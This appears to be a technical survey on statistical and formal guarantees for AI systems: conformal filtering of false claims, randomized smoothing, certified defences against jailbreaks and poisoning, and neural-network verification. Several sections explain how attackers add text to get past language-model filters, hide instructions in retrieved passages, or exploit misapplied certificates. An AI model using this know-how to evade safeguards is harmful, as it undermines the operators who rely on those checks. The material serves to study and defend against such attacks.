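The airline has met its target, yet two in five customers with hard questions get a reply containing a false claim. These may also be the customers whom a wrong reply would harm most. Conformal prediction does nothing by itself to prevent this, because it applies one threshold to everybody.

It would be better to guarantee 90% for each individual message. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why nobody can do this without further assumptions. They consider methods that predict a number, such as how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, by giving an interval. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had proved that a method that guarantees coverage for every individual case, whatever the distribution of the data, must give intervals of infinite expected length for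 almost every case that doesn't repeat exactly.

This is because the calibration data contain no case identical to the new one. The airline may have seen a thousand similar messages, but unless it assumes that similar messages behave similarly, it can't rule out that this one is an exception and everything in the draft is false. A filter with a 90% guarantee for each message would therefore have to return an empty reply at least nine times in ten.

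Barber and colleagues then considered the weaker goal of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. If only 0.5% of all cases fail, then even if all the failures fall in one tenth of the population, that tenth has a failure rate of 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to cover every possible group of that size. For the airline, 90% coverage for every group that makes up a tenth of its customers would mean 99% overall, and the filter would have to delete far more.

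The problem is much easier if the vendor names the groups in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the standard solution, which is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. The coverage guarantee then holds within every group. Each group needs its own calibration cases, so five groups with 99 cases each would need 495. The system must also be able to identify a new message's group before it replies. "Half-flown tickets" would work because the booking record shows them, whereas "messages that confuse the model" would not.

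### Methods that adapt to the question

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to get more even coverage without a list of groups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the question how strict the threshold needs to be. It divides each score by the prediction for that question, then calibrates as usual on separate data. The ordinary average guarantee still holds however poor the network is, because the network is fixed before calibration.

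They tested this on long answers in eight categories, such as films, cities and works of art, with 300 answers per category and a target coverage of 80%. The table shows the lowest and highest coverage among the categories.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everything | 73% to 86% | 65% to 88% |
| Adaptive threshold | 79% to 82% | 78% to 81% |
| Separate threshold for each category | 80% to 81% | 79% to 81% |

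The adaptive method did almost as well as separate thresholds without using the category labels. But its evenness across categories has only been shown experimentally, whereas separate calibration has a proven guarantee for each category. A vendor that knows which groups matter should probably calibrate them separately.

Both approaches delete many correct claims. To reach 80% on Gemma-3 12B, the filter deleted 81% of the correct claims with a single threshold and about the same share with the adaptive one, leaving between four and five claims per answer. The models tested were small and wrote long answers, which contain many claims that could be false. The best of the tested scores was also not very good at separating false claims from true ones.

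*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes a system that samples several answers to a question and returns a set that should contain at least one correct answer. The threshold for including an answer depends on features of the question, such as how well a separate checking model rates the sampled answers. The paper guarantees coverage on average under any weighting of the questions that the chosen features can express, rather than for each question.

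In a simulation with a 90% target, a single threshold gave 90.2% coverage overall but only 57.4% in the hardest of ten groups, close to the airline example above. Their method raised the worst group to 88.7% and kept overall coverage about the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the target was 95%. The worst group's coverage rose from 80% to 88%, and the average set shrank from 4.7 answers to 2.4.

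These are real improvements, but 88% is still well below 95%. The theorem doesn't guarantee 95% there, because the features used for GSM8K are a smooth function of difficulty and can't single out one group. A much simpler method that returned one answer per question reached 87% in the worst group and 96% overall. A set that contains a correct answer is useful only if somebody can pick that answer out. The airline could show such a set to a human agent but not to a customer.

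### When the new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which easily fails once a product is in use. Suppose a storm cancels hundreds of connecting flights, and half of the messages are now hard. For the filter that is right for 97.5% of easy messages and 60% of hard ones, the overall rate falls to 0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60%, or about 79%, even though the model, the policy and the threshold are unchanged. Changing any of them could also break the guarantee, as could an attacker who writes messages designed to get false claims past the filter.

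Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested how much this matters for systems with retrieval, which have the same basic design as the airline's assistant. They ran many open models of different sizes on biographies, mathematics problems and Google questions from the same three sources as Mohri and Hashimoto. Each model received a reference text that was meant to contain what it needed, such as the person's Wikipedia page. This removed retrieval errors from the experiment, so a real product would probably do worse. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, split the answers into claims, labelled them and merged the claims that remained after filtering. Its labelling errors therefore affect the thresholds as well as the results.

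In one experiment, Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter in two ways and tested it on answers by Qwen3-4B. When the calibration answers also came from Qwen3-4B, the filter behaved as the theory predicts. When they were the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, particularly at high targets, and the drop was significant on the mathematics problems. A few scoring methods seemed to withstand the change in calibration data, but they deleted many more true claims to do so, and they behaved differently with other models.

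The two calibration sets differed in their labellers as well as in the model that wrote the answers. People labelled the GPT-4 claims and GPT-5-nano labelled the others, so part of the drop may come from different labelling standards. Either change can happen in practice, so a vendor that replaces its language model or its labellers should calibrate again.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of correct answers fell sharply as the number of false claims rose. To prepare the filter, they then put false claims into the calibration answers too. The filter met its target again when the calibration answers contained at least as large a share of false claims as the test answers, but still missed it by a wide margin when the share was smaller. To use this fix, a vendor would have to know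 in advance how often its system will go wrong. Even when the shares matched, the filter returned many more empty answers.

A vendor can partly protect itself by labelling a fresh random sample every month and checking whether the rate still holds. The check finds a problem only after some customers have received bad replies, but it's much better than relying on a threshold from last year.

### Meeting the target with empty answers

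Conformal factuality counts a reply as correct if the filter deletes every claim in it, because an empty reply contains no false claims. The proof needs this convention, since a weak model could not otherwise reach a high target at any threshold. But it also lets a vendor reach any target by replying less often, much as a model can lower its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by declining to answer.

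Suppose the airline's filter meets its 90% target and 40% of its replies are empty. Empty replies contain nothing false, so the failures, up to 10% of all replies, are all among the other 60%. A customer who gets a non-empty reply may then have a 1 in 6 chance of reading something false. The vendor's "90% correct" is true as defined, but most customers would take it to mean that this chance is 1 in 10.

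For this reason, Chen and colleagues propose reporting several extra numbers, including the share of answers that aren't empty and the share of those that are fully correct. They also measure whether what remains is enough to answer the question, since a biography cut to "She was a writer" isn't empty but isn't much use. They found that at high targets, all the scoring methods kept only a limited share of the true claims, and many answers ended up empty or uninformative.

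A better score lets the filter remove false claims while deleting fewer true ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as or better than language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using a larger language model as the scorer did not reliably help.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) accepts or rejects whole answers instead of deleting parts of them. The system samples 20 complete answers, discards those whose claims, taken together, look too doubtful, and returns one of the rest or declines to answer. Declining is always an option and counts as correct here too. The paper compares this method with claim deletion on answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

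On mathematics problems, deletion left many answers incomplete once the target reached 60%, because each step in a proof depends on earlier ones. The new method kept more answers complete, and among the questions it answered, the share with a complete solution rose with the target. The comparison was less clear on biographies. A language model used as a judge rated heavily cut biographies above refusals, and the biographies that the new method returned were slightly less likely to be entirely true. The airline would probably prefer a refusal to a partial explanation of its refund rules.

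Suppose a vendor calibrates the airline's filter on 999 randomly chosen messages from November 2026, with staff labelling the claims in the replies as customers would see them. It uses the 916th smallest score instead of the 900th, so that the 90% holds with 95% confidence rather than only on average over calibration sets. It then runs the filter on a fresh sample and finds that 22% of the replies are empty. The vendor could truthfully print: "For English-language messages like those our customers sent in November 2026, at least 90% of version 4.2's replies contain no false statement about our refund policy (95% confidence). This counts empty replies, roughly 22% of the total, as correct. The 90% figure may not hold for some kinds of question, or if the questions change."

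## Certified robustness: protection against a defined set of changes

A low average failure rate gives little protection when an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who wants to get a particular message past the airline's filter can keep changing it until the filter misses it. The versions that get through may be very rare in ordinary traffic but still easy to find on purpose.

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an attacker can usually make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, using a change too small for people to notice. Many proposed defences worked against the attacks their designers tried, but most of them later failed against stronger attacks. Passing such a test shows only that the testers didn't find an attack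 that worked.

A certificate, by contrast, rules out a successful attack using any change within a defined set. The set comes from a threat model, a list of what we assume an attacker can do. The usual threat model for images assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network and can change the image in any way up to some distance r. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) adds that the attacker must choose the change before the defender draws any random numbers, a condition that matters for the method described next.

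### Voting over noisy copies

A computer stores an image as a long list of brightness values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. A distance of 0.5 could mean that one value changed by half the scale, or that 1,000 values each changed by about 4 of the 255 steps that image files use.

Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, replaces the network's single answer with a vote:

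1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on 100 copies to guess which class will win the vote.
3. Run it on a fresh set of copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that class.
4. From the count, use the Clopper–Pearson method to compute p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.
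5. If p is above ½, report the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, decline to answer.

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If the bound p is right, no change to the image shorter than R can alter the vote's outcome. The network's answer on a single copy may still change, because the certificate covers only the vote.

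The proof asks what the worst possible classifier would do. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and for a small δ the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Of all the classifiers that give the winning class to a share p of the old cloud, the one that loses most of this share after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share in the new cloud is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

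which stays above ½ as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier does at least as well, so the certificate holds for any network, however large, and nobody has to look inside it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, in the two-class case, p alone can't support a larger radius.

In practice, the number of copies limits the radius. Suppose σ = 0.5 and every copy gets the same class. Cohen and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong, so p is 0.001^(1/n) after n copies.

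| Noisy copies, all agreeing | p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as much computation makes the certified radius only about 2.5 times as large. Certifying a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million noisy copies of an image. These limits apply even to a classifier that gives every image the same class, although no change to an image could alter its decisions. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

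### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The standard test is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, taking 110 seconds per image.

Much of the later progress came from removing noise from the noisy copies before classifying them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing image-generation model to remove the noise and an existing classifier to label the result, and reached 71% without training either model. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the cases where the noise removal goes most wrong. They also reran Carlini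 and colleagues' method with some training of the classifier.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, as rerun in 2025 | 68% | 59% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the 95% interval for their 74% result runs from about 64% to 82%. The gain over the rerun at radius 0.5 is six images. Still, the trend since 2019 is clear, and their system certified most of the 79% of images it classified correctly.

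More recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 in 10.8 seconds per image, compared with 123.5 seconds for ordinary smoothing on the same hardware. Its method runs the network once, approximates mathematically how noise would affect the output, and draws samples from that approximation instead of running the network on noisy copies of the image.

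The result may not be a certificate in the original sense, because the Clopper–Pearson bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, which the paper's theorem limits only up to an unspecified constant. In the same comparison, ordinary smoothing with a network trained without noise got 0.4% of images right, because such networks fail badly on noisy images. The new method also starts from such a network, but it got 67% right. If the approximation closely matched what the network does with real noisy copies, the two figures should be similar.

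Zargarbashi and colleagues are more explicit about what they give up. They use a test that needs less computation, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, to predict whether an image's classification would stay stable. They set the threshold on calibration images with a method related to conformal prediction. In their main example, full smoothing took 2,000 runs of the network per image and certified 70% of images at a radius of 0.14. The faster test took 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the class, and approved 56%.

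In return, they allow false approvals at an average rate of up to 5%. This limit holds for any change the attacker chooses within the radius, provided the original images come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker who can also choose the original image could look for ones on which the low-compute test fails. For a vendor, a limit on the failure rate that holds under one kind of attack is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary test provides, but a weaker one than a certificate for each image.

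### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only stability, so a classifier can be certified on every image and still be useless. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with a probability of 75%. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because testers can check the classifier's output against the right answers, which nobody knows for new images in use.

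An attacked image can also receive a certificate. Suppose the airline checks passport photographs and certifies each one to a radius of 0.5. An attacker who changes a photograph by a distance of 2 may move it well inside the region of a wrong class, where it will also be certified. If the attacker cannot exceed 0.5, the certificate establishes that the unaltered photograph would have received the same decision. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend showing them only to trusted users.

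The distance may also be a poor measure of how visible a change is. A full-size ImageNet picture has about 150,000 brightness values. Changing each by one step out of 255 would be invisible, but the total distance would be about 1.5, three times the radius at which papers usually report their headline results. Rotating the picture slightly can produce a much larger distance.

With the usual settings, each attempt at certification has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a radius that is too large, so a service that processes a million images might issue up to 1,000 false certificates. Even when the certificate is right, an attacker may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the system declines to answer. Whether that does harm depends on how the airline handles declined cases.

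Mistakes in applying the theorem are harder to quantify. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examined systems that discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Suppose such a system discards 90% of the copies, and 90% of the remainder vote for one class. With σ = 0.5, putting p = 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 0.64. But the proof needs the probability that a copy survives and also votes for the class, which is only 9%. The runner-up has at most 1%, and the general version of the formula then gives

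R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.25.

In a publicly released filter of this kind, Khilji and colleagues found changes that altered the decision even though they were within the radius given by the wrong formula. A buyer should therefore ask whether anyone outside the company has checked that the theorem's assumptions hold for the product.

Cullen and colleagues worry that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", because users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections. They accept, with reservations, that partial protection is better than none. Their complaint is largely about wording, and a vendor could address much of it by stating next to the claim which changes the guarantee covers.

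### Why text is harder

For photographs, it is reasonable to want the same decision after any tiny change, since a tiny change can't turn a cat into a dog. But changing one word of a text can reverse its meaning. An airline should treat "My flight was cancelled" and "My flight was not cancelled" differently. A certificate that the judge will still release a reply after somebody inserts any one word would guarantee a mistake if that word is "not".

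The opposite problem is just as serious, because a certificate can fail to cover a rewording that keeps the meaning. "I'd like my money back" and "Please refund the fare" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, so a certificate covering up to three changed words wouldn't extend from one to the other. Counting changed words or characters gives a precise threat model but is a bad measure of how much the meaning has changed. Nobody has a formal measure of meaning to replace it.

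Some earlier certificates avoid part of this problem by covering only word swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. But an attacker has no reason to keep to the list. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that attacks on images try to escape human notice, whereas the person sending a manipulative message to a language model is the attacker, so the added text doesn't need to be hidden. It can be obvious nonsense, and longer than the request.

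The mathematics doesn't carry over directly either. Words aren't numbers, so bell-curve noise has no natural equivalent for text, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes. Certified defences for language models have to alter the text in some other way.

### Erasing and checking

Kumar and colleagues simplified the problem by certifying only that a filter keeps blocking a harmful request after an attacker adds text to it. They didn't try to certify that harmless requests stay accepted, since people rarely want their own harmless requests blocked.

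The erase-and-check method works with any filter. To protect against text added at the end of a message, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and runs the filter on each shortened version as well as the full message. If the filter blocks any version, erase-and-check blocks the message. If the filter blocks a request P and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it, one of the versions checked is exactly P, so erase-and-check blocks the message. This holds regardless of which tokens the attacker added or how they found them.

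It does require the filter to give the same verdict every time it sees P. If the verdict varies, the guarantee is that erase-and-check is at least as likely to block the altered message as the filter is to block P.

Kumar and colleagues built one filter by giving instructions to Llama 2, an open language model, and another by training DistilBERT, a much smaller model. With nothing added to the requests, the Llama 2 filter blocked 92% of the harmful requests in a standard collection and missed 8%. The proof shows that the 92% also holds for every altered version. The DistilBERT filter blocked 100%, but its training examples included requests from the same collection, so it may do worse on other requests.

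The additional checks cause some safe requests to be blocked. A photographer might ask, "How do I shoot my sister's wedding on film?" With the last few tokens removed, this becomes "How do I shoot my sister", which a filter could reasonably block. When Kumar and colleagues removed up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check wrongly blocked 3% of safe requests with the Llama 2 filter and 2% with DistilBERT. They had trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe requests to reduce these errors.

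The amount of computation depends heavily on where the attacker may add text. For a message of 70 tokens with up to 20 added, the number of texts to check is as follows.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,200 |
| Scattered throughout the message | more than 10¹⁷ |

If the added tokens can be scattered through the text, even three of them would require about 57,000 checks. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened texts. One detected more than 90% of attacked requests while checking 30% of the texts. But these versions have no certificate, and the detection rate comes from tests against a single attack program.

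If the airline used the version for added endings, it could promise, with proof, that every message its filter blocks will stay blocked when somebody adds up to 20 tokens to the end. The promise would not cover a rewritten message, because that is a new P, which the filter might never have blocked. The airline would still need an ordinary test to estimate how many unacceptable messages the filter blocks.

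### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (2023) is closer to randomized smoothing. The defence makes N copies of a message, changes some characters in each at random, and runs the language model on every copy. A classifier then labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a reply from the majority group. The reasoning is that text designed to manipulate a model tends to be fragile, so a few random typos should stop it from working.

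The certificate is a formula for the probability that the majority of replies are harmless. It assumes the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once k or more of its characters change. Unlike the assumptions behind Cohen and colleagues' theorem, this is a claim about how attacks behave, and a defender can't verify it for attacks nobody has seen yet.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two open models with 7 billion parameters, using attacks based on 500 harmful requests. The attacks' success rate fell quickly as more characters changed but did not reach zero. The curve they fitted for one attack on Llama 2 levels off at 1.3% for scattered changes.

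They therefore propose the weaker assumption that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with a probability of at most ε. In their worked example, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%, for which the fitted curve gives k = 6. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough to defend against this kind of attack with 95% probability.

This is more realistic, but closer to a test result than to a certificate. The formula is valid only if the 5% holds for each attack separately, but the fitted curve averages over many attacks. If one attack in 20 survived every alteration and the others survived none, the average would also be 5%, and no number of copies would stop that one attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker can't adapt to the random changes, and they found that a different type of attack needs a larger k. A vendor that measures ε on known attacks is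 again assuming that future attackers will resemble past ones, an assumption certificates were supposed to remove.

The defence needs N runs of the language model for each message. It may also harm ordinary service, because the customer receives a reply to an altered copy of their message. If the system changes 10% of the characters, a six-character booking reference has about a 47% chance of at least one error.

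### Certificates from 2026

The *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* removes random parts of the user's text instead of changing characters. It leaves the developer's instructions and the formatting around the message intact, since damaging them would break the application. Removal can support a certificate because most of the shortened copies will leave out a small alteration. If an attacker changes 2 words in a 100-word message, and each copy keeps 10 words at random, about 81% of copies contain neither changed word. But 10 words may not preserve the message's meaning, so this kind of defence has to trade usefulness for protection.

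Under the threat model, an attack can appear only in the user's text. The airline's assistant also reads retrieved passages, and the certificate would not cover an instruction hidden in one of them unless the airline treated the passages as untrusted text too.

In a different threat model, the attacker tampers with the training data before the product exists. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents what it describes as the first certificates against such tampering for generated text, including agents' tool calls. These certificates don't protect against manipulative messages, and erase-and-check doesn't protect against poisoned training data, so a buyer can't tell which problem a product with "certified robustness" addresses unless the vendor names the threat model.

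In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) take their proof from control theory, where engineers use it to keep robots inside a safe region. They record a language model's internal activity during safe and unsafe replies, and train small networks to draw a boundary between the two. At each token the model writes, they use a formula to check whether its activity has crossed the boundary and, if so, to calculate the smallest correction that moves it back towards the safe side.

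Control theory proves that activity that starts inside the boundary stays inside, under certain assumptions about how the activity changes from one token to the next. But the boundary is itself learned, and Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees are conditional on it capturing the intended safety property. If the boundary wrongly classes some harmful replies as safe, the model can still write them even though the proof holds. In tests with four families of models and ten attacks, the method substantially reduced the share of attacks that succeeded. Those results are good evidence about the ten attacks, but the proof doesn't extend them to other attacks.

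## Formal verification of a trained network

Most of the certificates in the previous section come from adding steps around a network, such as noise, votes or erased tokens, and their proofs hold whatever the network contains. Formal verification instead analyzes a particular network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A verifier is a program that takes the network, a set of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in the set. It returns either a proof that the property always holds or a counterexample, which is an input in the set for which the property fails. If it finds neither within its time limit, it gives no answer.

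### Two units by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers handle well are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Trying values of x one at a time can't prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

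Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Since x + 1 is between 0 and 2, so is h₁, and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The output y = h₁ − h₂ is therefore at most 2 − 0 = 2 and at least 0 − 1 = −1. The upper bound of 2 doesn't prove that y is at most 1.5.

The true range of y is 0 to 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x. h₁ reaches 2 only when x = 1, and h₂ is 0 only when x is 0 or less, so the two can't happen together. Splitting the range of x into pieces and bounding each one separately removes much of the error.

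| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The first split proves the property for negative x but not for positive x. After a second split, y is at most 1.5 in every piece, which completes the proof. If the property were instead that y is at most 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove it, and the verifier should return a counterexample such as x = 0.5, where y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

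A verifier can avoid some splits by carrying formulas forward instead of ranges. When x is between 0 and 1, both units are on, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The leading verifiers do something similar for large networks by bounding each unit above and below with a linear formula.

Once we fix every ReLU as on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check exactly. Splitting the problem into these cases will therefore eventually settle any question about linear bounds, but n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

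### The aircraft collision networks

The field's first realistic test was a network with 300 ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

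Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out failures between the simulated cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so any method will probably be very slow in the worst case. Their program split on a unit only after repeatedly failing to satisfy that unit's constraint in other ways. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

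"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" proves, for example, that 42 of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For another property, it reports proofs for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computation in total, and timeouts on the other four.

One counterexample showed a network disagreeing with the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another concerned a requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the mistake was in the requirement. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

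### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best evidence on current verifiers comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers ran 13 verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

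| Networks | Parameters | Property to check | Answered by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Filters for short texts | 4,000 | same label for a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label after tiny changes to an image | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same label after small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
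| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | no misclassification after changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |

Questions about ACAS Xu once took anywhere from seconds to days to resolve. Verifiers now have a limit of 116 seconds per question, and three of them resolved all 186.

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but much harder to verify, partly because the transformer design, which language models also use, multiplies and rescales numbers in ways that are hard to bound well with linear formulas. Difficulty also depends on how the questions were chosen. The designers of the transformer set removed questions that a simple method could answer, and the designers of another set deliberately included ones on which α,β-CROWN had run out of time. The 94% therefore doesn't estimate the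 chance of success on a buyer's own network.

Verifiers have got as far as small language models, but with much weaker results. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the next token from GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the one it highlights, it certified 40% of 50 samples. It multiplied its estimate of the approximation error by a safety factor of two, because a smaller factor had allowed some false certificates. Tests found no false certificates with the larger factor, but the factor was itself chosen by testing, so the guarantee rests partly on tests. It also covers only one token of output, and a user can't make changes that small by typing different words.

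### When the verifier is wrong

In this competition, a "proof" is usually only the verifier's verdict. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Until then, a buyer has to trust that the verifier has no bugs, and some verifiers have them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results marked as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, while the winner had one. The developer of SobolBox, another entrant, calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" because the tool samples the network's outputs and may miss a violation.

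Organisers can catch a false proof only if somebody produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT got credit for proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have found a better method, but a program that always answered "proved" could have got the same score, because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also had ten results marked wrong on other questions, so accepting its 200 proofs without an independent check would be unwise.

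The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Two people at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. Good verifiers are evidently becoming easier to build, which makes independent checking of their proofs more useful.

### From pictures to messages

The text filters in the competition are the closest match to the airline's. In one set of messages, users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and another set contains medical questions. A sentence encoder, a separate trained model, turns each message into a list of numbers, which a small network then labels. For each message the filter should recognise, the designers generated rewordings, some with a language model. They drew the smallest box around the resulting points in a 30-dimensional space and asked whether the network labels every point in the box correctly.

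The answer was yes for 418 boxes and no for 662, although the designers had trained the networks to resist such changes. Even the 418 proofs start from the numbers and don't cover the encoder. If a customer's rewording falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, took a similar approach to larger guards. They trained three classifiers to detect harmful messages, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Current verifiers can't handle the whole of such a model, so they verified only the last layer. By then the model has reduced the message to a list of numbers x, and the layer computes a score

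s = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The classifier blocks the message if s is above a threshold. Because σ always rises with z, the score is lowest at the corner of the box where each number with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and each number with a negative weight is at the upper end. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box. This proof is exact and takes almost no computation.

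Kezins and colleagues decided where to put the boxes by running 10,000 toxic examples through each classifier and recording the numbers that reached the last layer. They tried one box around all the examples and several smaller boxes around clusters of them, and they also rotated the boxes to fit the data more closely. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds they tested, because the toxic region always contained a point that the classifier would pass.

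### What the failed boxes mean

A box can fail verification even if the classifier catches every example used to build it. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers and computes z = 2x₁ − x₂. Two toxic messages have the values (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have z = 2 and a score of 0.88, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 blocks them. But the smallest upright box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where z = −2 and the score is 0.12. Rotating the box would fix this example. In hundreds of dimensions, though, a box has far more corners than there are examples, and most of its volume is far from any of them.

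Nobody knows whether any message would produce the numbers at such a corner. Kezins and colleagues explain that they can't turn a point back into text. Some of the regions also contained harmless messages, so a classifier ought to pass some points in them. On fresh examples, the single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the toxic messages but also roughly half of the benign ones.

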